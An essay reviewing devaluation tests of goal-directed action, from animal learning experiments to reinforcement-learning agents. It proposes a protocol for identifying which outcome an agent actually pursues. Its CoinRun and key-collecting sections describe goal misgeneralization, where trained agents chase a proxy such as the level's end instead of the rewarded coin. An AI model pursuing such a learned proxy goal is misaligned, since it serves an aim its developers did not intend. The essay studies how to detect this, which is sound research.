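People usually explain an action by a belief and a desire together. Someone opens the fridge because they want a beer and think there is one inside. In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for explaining an animal's action in this way:

- The action depends on a belief that it causes access to the outcome. If it stops having that effect, the animal should stop performing it.
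- The action depends on a desire for the outcome. If the outcome loses its value, the animal should stop working for it.

A devaluation test examines whether an animal acts out of desire for the outcome. To test whether it also acts on a belief that the action will produce that outcome, an experimenter can use contingency degradation or an omission test, in which acting cancels a reward. In an experiment by Hershberger, chicks kept approaching a food bowl even though backing away would have worked better. Heyes and Dickinson took this as a sign that the chicks' approach was not based on a belief that it would get them food.

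The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks still got food about 30% of the time, which might have sustained a mistaken belief. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, answered with data from a pigeon. The bird had learned that a small visual signal meant food, so it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then made each peck cancel the food, and the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. The food returned, and the bird began to peck again. This cycle occurred twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but it brought the pecking back, as we would expect if the signal attracted the bird only because it predicted food.

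Allen and Bekoff also argued that no experiment can test a belief in isolation, since a prediction may fail because some other assumption is wrong. Heyes and Dickinson accept this. A researcher who expected thirst to change a rat's desire for sugar solution could wrongly conclude that the rat had no such desire, when it had only lacked the chance for incentive learning. They defend their criteria as a practical safeguard, because without some conditions under which we give up explanations based on belief and desire, we could apply such explanations to a sunflower that turns towards the sun.

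They add that evolution can make an animal's behaviour look rational in its natural surroundings even if the animal has no beliefs. An experimenter therefore has to test the animal where its actions have different effects from usual. Training can likewise make an artificial agent's behaviour look rational even if the agent has no beliefs.

A different worry is that using the criteria as a definition decides too early what counts as having a goal. Allen (1995), in *Intentionality*, compares the study of mental states to the early study of gold. Before chemists understood atoms, they recognised gold by its colour, density and hardness, but defining gold by those properties would have been a mistake. Similarly, researchers can use devaluation to pick out cases worth studying and revise the category as they learn more. Butterfill, in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that there are at least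 two kinds of purposive action because no single model fits every case.

The criteria apply to particular actions, not to whole animals. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley argues that animals can have reasons for acting that are bound to one context, which she calls "islands of practical rationality". Gremel and Costa's mice fit this description, since their pressing depended on the food's value in one setting but not in another. Failing the test in one box is therefore poor evidence that an animal cannot act for an outcome elsewhere.

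### Goals that come from learning

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin starts from the less demanding question of what distinguishes an artificial agent from a system that merely performs a function. He draws first on a theory by Fred Dretske. A bird, for example, learns to peck at red pellets because a state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, and pecking in that state brings food. For Dretske, the pecking is an action because learning connected the state to the behaviour, and did so partly because the state indicated pellets.

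Butlin thinks this account is too broad. AlexNet, a network that labels images, also learns to output "panda" when it is in an internal state that correlates with pictures of pandas. But its labels don't affect which pictures come next, whereas a reinforcement learner's outputs affect its later inputs. The reinforcement learner learns to favour an output because of the rewards that follow, sometimes many steps later. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and argues that it is enough for an agent to have goals.

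*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) adds a more demanding category: systems that use a model of their environment to search through possible futures. We may reasonably say that such systems can act for reasons. Their search has counterparts to Heyes and Dickinson's belief and desire, because it combines a prediction of an action's outcome with the value of that outcome.

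Neither of Butlin's categories matches the devaluation results. A model-free learner has goals in his less demanding sense but still fails, because it learned its action for the sake of reward and the action no longer depends on what the reward is worth. A successor learner passes without searching ahead, while PlaNet failed even though it searched ahead. Saying that an agent "has a goal" can therefore mean that it learned the action because of the outcome, or that the outcome's present value still controls the action. Devaluation tests only the second. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree and as one of several dimensions of agency, so a single pass or fail is also unlikely to settle whether a system is an agent.

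### Passing with a trained rule

An agent can pass a devaluation test without knowing what its action produces if its input includes a signal of its own needs. Suppose an agent has two levers. The left one produces food and the right one salty water, and in each round a signal shows whether the agent is hungry or thirsty. Food is worth 1 when it is hungry and nothing when it is thirsty, and the reverse is true of the water. After enough practice, a model-free learner has stored these values:

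| Signal | Left lever | Right lever |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hungry | 1 | 0 |
| Thirsty | 0 | 1 |

The experimenter takes the hungry agent away from the levers, feeds it and lets it become thirsty. When it first returns, it presses the correct lever, even if no lever produces anything during the test. The agent has only moved to another row of its table, although its choice looks like a response to the lower value of food. It could make the same choice without any information about food or water.

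A change the agent has never practised can reveal that it is following a rule. In another room, the experimenter gives the hungry agent food that now makes it sick, so that eating is worth −1. When the agent returns to the levers, the signal still shows hunger and the stored values are still 1 for left and 0 for right, so it goes left. A learner that predicts food from the left lever and uses food's new value would compare −1 with 0 and go right.

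The experimenter could also test the agent with a new need, by adding a signal for a lack of salt. In that state, the agent would try both outcomes away from the levers and learn that the salty water is now worth 1 and the food 0. An agent that predicts outcomes would then press the lever for salty water. The table has no row for this signal, and a neural network used instead of the table might choose correctly by luck. Training other copies with the levers swapped would rule that out.

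An agent following a trained rule can pass the test most easily when the experimenter changes only its hunger or thirst. This is less of a problem with rats that had only encountered the lever when thirsty, because they had no chance to learn a separate response for when they were not thirsty.

An agent can also pass the test through Pavlovian attraction, which designers sometimes build in. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes an agent whose choices depend partly on the value of the cues it encounters.

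### Failing while the outcome still matters

An agent can also fail the test even though it has a goal. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that an animal's behaviour shows what it wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. If a rat goes to a box where it recently got a shock, it may not mind shocks, or it may think the box is safe today. An agent may also lack information about its own state. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes children who become grumpy after missing a meal and discover how hungry they are only at the first bite.

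Experimenters can also misread a partial failure. Eder and Dignath (2019) note in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* that some researchers have attributed the little work rats still do for a devalued food to habit, although incomplete devaluation could also explain it.

A response that ignores the outcome's value can still depend on which outcome it is. Eder and Dignath describe an experiment in which Holland taught hungry rats that one signal meant sugar and another meant pellets. The rats also learned separately to pull a chain and press a lever for the same two foods. Each signal then made them perform the action that earned the matching food. They had never performed either action during the signals, so an ordinary stimulus-response link cannot explain this. After Holland paired one food with a toxin, the rats worked less for it overall, but its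 signal still increased their work for it as much as before. The signal seems to have reminded the rats of the food but not of how bad it was.

A stronger devaluation may remove a signal's effect on responses. In a study with people, making a currency worthless removed the effect of its signal. Eder and Dignath found in later work that reducing a currency's value from 1 to 0 weakened the signal's effect, but doubling the value did not strengthen it. An outcome's value can therefore have only partial control over responses, and lowering the value can change them when raising it does not.

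The experimenter may also devalue the wrong thing. Eder and Dignath give the example of a man who drinks a beer after work, whatever it tastes like, because it is part of enjoying his evening. If the taste were spoiled, he would keep drinking and his behavior would look habitual, although he might stop at once if beer began to ruin his evenings.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play it from images. Collecting the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else was rewarded. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

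When the researchers put the coin elsewhere in new levels, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. It still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, so it had kept its skills, which makes this a clear case of goal misgeneralization.

The number of coins an agent collects can hide whether it is pursuing them, since it may hit a coin by accident on its way to the end of the level. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may mean only that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

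Langosco and colleagues then tested whether the agent was instead trying to move right or to reach the wall where the coin used to be. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. They also examined the critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and showing it a coin made no noticeable difference to them. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned to favour different things, neither of which was the coin.

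More varied training largely fixes the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere in a level.

Moving the coin separates outcomes that always occurred together in training, so it is a good test of which of them the agent approaches. It doesn't devalue the coin, which is still worth 10, so it doesn't show whether the agent approaches something because of its value. Langosco and colleagues also say their results do not show that the network had learned to search for the best way to reach a goal.

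### Three ways to devalue a coin

A direct devaluation would lower the coin's reward from 10 to 0 and see whether a trained agent still collects it. But once training is over, the CoinRun agent chooses its action by

$$a_t \sim \pi_{\theta}(\,\cdot \mid x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the image on the screen and the weights $\theta$ no longer change. The reward is in neither. If the experimenter changes it, the agent gets the same images and acts in the same way. This would be just as true of an agent that had learned to seek coins wherever they were, so its failure to adjust would reveal nothing about its goal. Devaluing the coin has no defined meaning for this agent until the experimenter decides how the new value is to reach it.

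The choice can affect the result even in people. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which people learned to fear a face by getting a shock after seeing it, watching someone else get one, or being told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it clearly. When it appeared too briefly for them to see consciously, the people who had only been told about the shock no longer reacted.

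The experimenter could train the agent further in a short room where the coin gives no reward, then return it to full levels. If its behaviour there is unchanged, that may only reflect how the agent learns, as with a network retrained only in room A. If it now avoids coins, the training may have created an aversion instead of revealing an old goal.

Earlier training also affects the result of later training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to seek one kind of object in a maze and then another. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, and an existing preference could stop a new one from forming. Schulz and Scheuber recommend comparing a retrained agent with a copy given the same training steps on neutral material. The experimenter should also stop all learning before the test. In *CoinRun*, one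 agent that kept learning in the test levels went back for the coin even though it received no information about reward.

Langosco's agent had no memory of earlier images or rewards, so it could not use them to learn the coin's new value. A recurrent network that has learned to use its past rewards could. But if its training included coins that lost their value, it might have learned a rule for that case. Training should therefore change the value of other objects, and the coin's value should change only in the test. With a language model, the experimenter also has to rule out obedience as an explanation, and to check the effect of reading about the training by testing a copy that has only been told about it.

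An experimenter could try to lower the value that the network assigns to the coin by editing the network's internal activity. Editing the critic would not change the agent's behaviour, because the trained agent doesn't use the critic to choose actions. Removing the coin from the network's representation of the screen would show whether the coin affects the agent's actions, but an agent that cannot detect a coin will not go to it, whatever its value. A real devaluation would leave the agent able to recognise the coin and change only how strongly that recognition attracts it. This is possible only if the network separates recognition from attraction, and the experimenter would have to check that the agent still played the game as well as before.

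Of the three ways to devalue an outcome, doing it through context is best for an agent that has learned to use context, because the weights stay the same. For many other agents, further training is the only option, but it changes the agent whose goal the test is supposed to reveal. Editing the network is promising mainly where researchers already understand how it makes the choice.

### What a goal predicts

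Saying that the CoinRun agent wants something is useful only if it predicts more than a description of what the agent learned to do. "It runs right and jumps over obstacles" predicts the agent's behaviour in most levels, and it also correctly predicts that the agent will pass through the permeable wall. "It wants to reach the wall" wrongly predicts that the agent will stop there. Running right also cannot be devalued, because it is a response and not an outcome.

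An agent's goal is more useful for predicting its behaviour when it has to choose between things it never had to choose between before. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object of one colour and shape in a maze, then gave them mazes with two objects and recorded which they reached first. They tested 276 pairs and used each agent's choices in some of them to give every object a score. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, although the training had not rewarded this consistency.

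How much this shows depends on what a goal is. Shea writes in *Representation and Agency* that instrumentalist accounts of agency rest on patterns in behaviour and so require some coherence, whereas realist accounts depend on the right kinds of internal representation. For an instrumentalist, Brown and Young's scores are good evidence of goals. A realist could reply that some shapes simply attract the agents more than others, as a lever that signals food attracts a rat, and that this attraction would make their choices equally consistent.

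Langosco and colleagues estimate the probability that an agent is goal-directed by comparing how likely its path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how likely it would be if it were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, an agent that went to where its goal used to be had a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed, while one that behaved randomly away from its usual path had a probability of 0.07. The method distinguishes competent pursuit of the wrong place from incompetence, but they say it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It also cannot show whether the agent would stop going to a place that had lost its value.

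If an agent takes a door because its goal is the coin behind it, making coins worthless in a separate setting should change which door it takes, and so should moving the coin behind another door. If the agent has only learned to respond to the door, we would expect neither change.

### Devaluing each candidate in turn

The CoinRun results suggest how to run a devaluation test when nobody knows what the agent's goal is. In CoinRun, the candidate goals are the coin, the wall and the right-hand end of the level. The test needs an agent that has a memory, receives reward as part of its input, and has learned to use that information.

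1. Build rooms that each contain only one candidate: a coin in the open, a wall on the left, or an open right-hand end. As long as the candidates occur together, devaluing one devalues them all.
2. Let the agent learn which of several doors leads to which room, with equal reward in each. Swap the doors for some copies, so that a preference for one side cannot explain the result.
3. Give each copy a record of visits in which one candidate loses its value. The visits start inside the room. In a control copy, an unrelated object loses its value instead.
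4. Check that the information has arrived by offering the agent the devalued candidate directly, next to something neutral. Then restore the copy to its state before this check, so that the check cannot teach it anything.
5. Return the agent to the doors, with the rooms out of sight, and record its first choice. Restore its memory and repeat this in many new levels.
6. Do the same with a rise in value, and with the rooms behind the doors exchanged.

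The measure for a candidate $g$ is how much less often the agent chooses it when it has lost its value than when the unrelated object has:

$$D_g = P(\text{choose } g \mid \text{control}) - P(\text{choose } g \mid g \text{ devalued}).$$

Suppose the control copy chooses the coin's door in 70% of levels and the copy with the worthless coin chooses it in 15%. Then $D$ is 0.55 for the coin. If the control copy chooses the right-hand end in 20% of levels and the copy with the worthless right-hand end chooses it in 18%, $D$ is only 0.02 for that end. This pattern would be good evidence that the agent goes through doors to get coins. If $D$ is instead close to zero for every candidate but each copy passes the check in step 4, the agent probably has a learned response to the doors or a goal that is not on the list.

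The repetition in step 5 matters for interpretation as well as statistics. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, argues that to interpret an animal's behavior in terms of belief and desire, we need to see how it acts across a class of situations, not just in a single episode. Hiding the rooms matters because an agent that can see a worthless coin might avoid it without knowing where any door leads.

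### Is devaluation the cleanest test?

Devaluation is a useful test because it changes how much the agent wants an outcome without changing its available actions or the outcomes they lead to. When an experiment uses two outcomes and tests the agent in extinction, a drop only in the action that earned the devalued outcome rules out a plain habit, a stored action value and a general loss of energy. The drop appears before the agent has experienced any new result of acting.

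Contingency degradation is better at testing whether an agent knows that its action causes the outcome, but a model-free learner can usually pass by relearning as it acts. Transition revaluation is better at detecting an agent that relies on an outdated successor table. In a very small maze, however, an agent can pass this test with little planning. When the contents of the two rooms are swapped, it will switch its choice if it learns the rooms' new values and looks one step ahead.

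The main weakness of devaluation tests is that the agent must be able to learn the outcome's new value outside the setting where it acts. Other tests sometimes avoid this, because an experimenter can show a frozen policy a new layout, or new means of reaching the goal, through its ordinary input. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test on an agent that was rewarded for each chest it opened with a key. In training, chests outnumbered keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though the spare keys could not bring more reward and it could see that few chests were left.

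Devaluation is the clearest behavioural test of whether an outcome's current value controls an action, provided that the agent can learn that value and the experimenter has checked that it did. For a frozen policy that sees only the screen, moving the coin or adding spare keys is more informative, but a failure still doesn't show whether the agent values keys or has only learned to pick them up.
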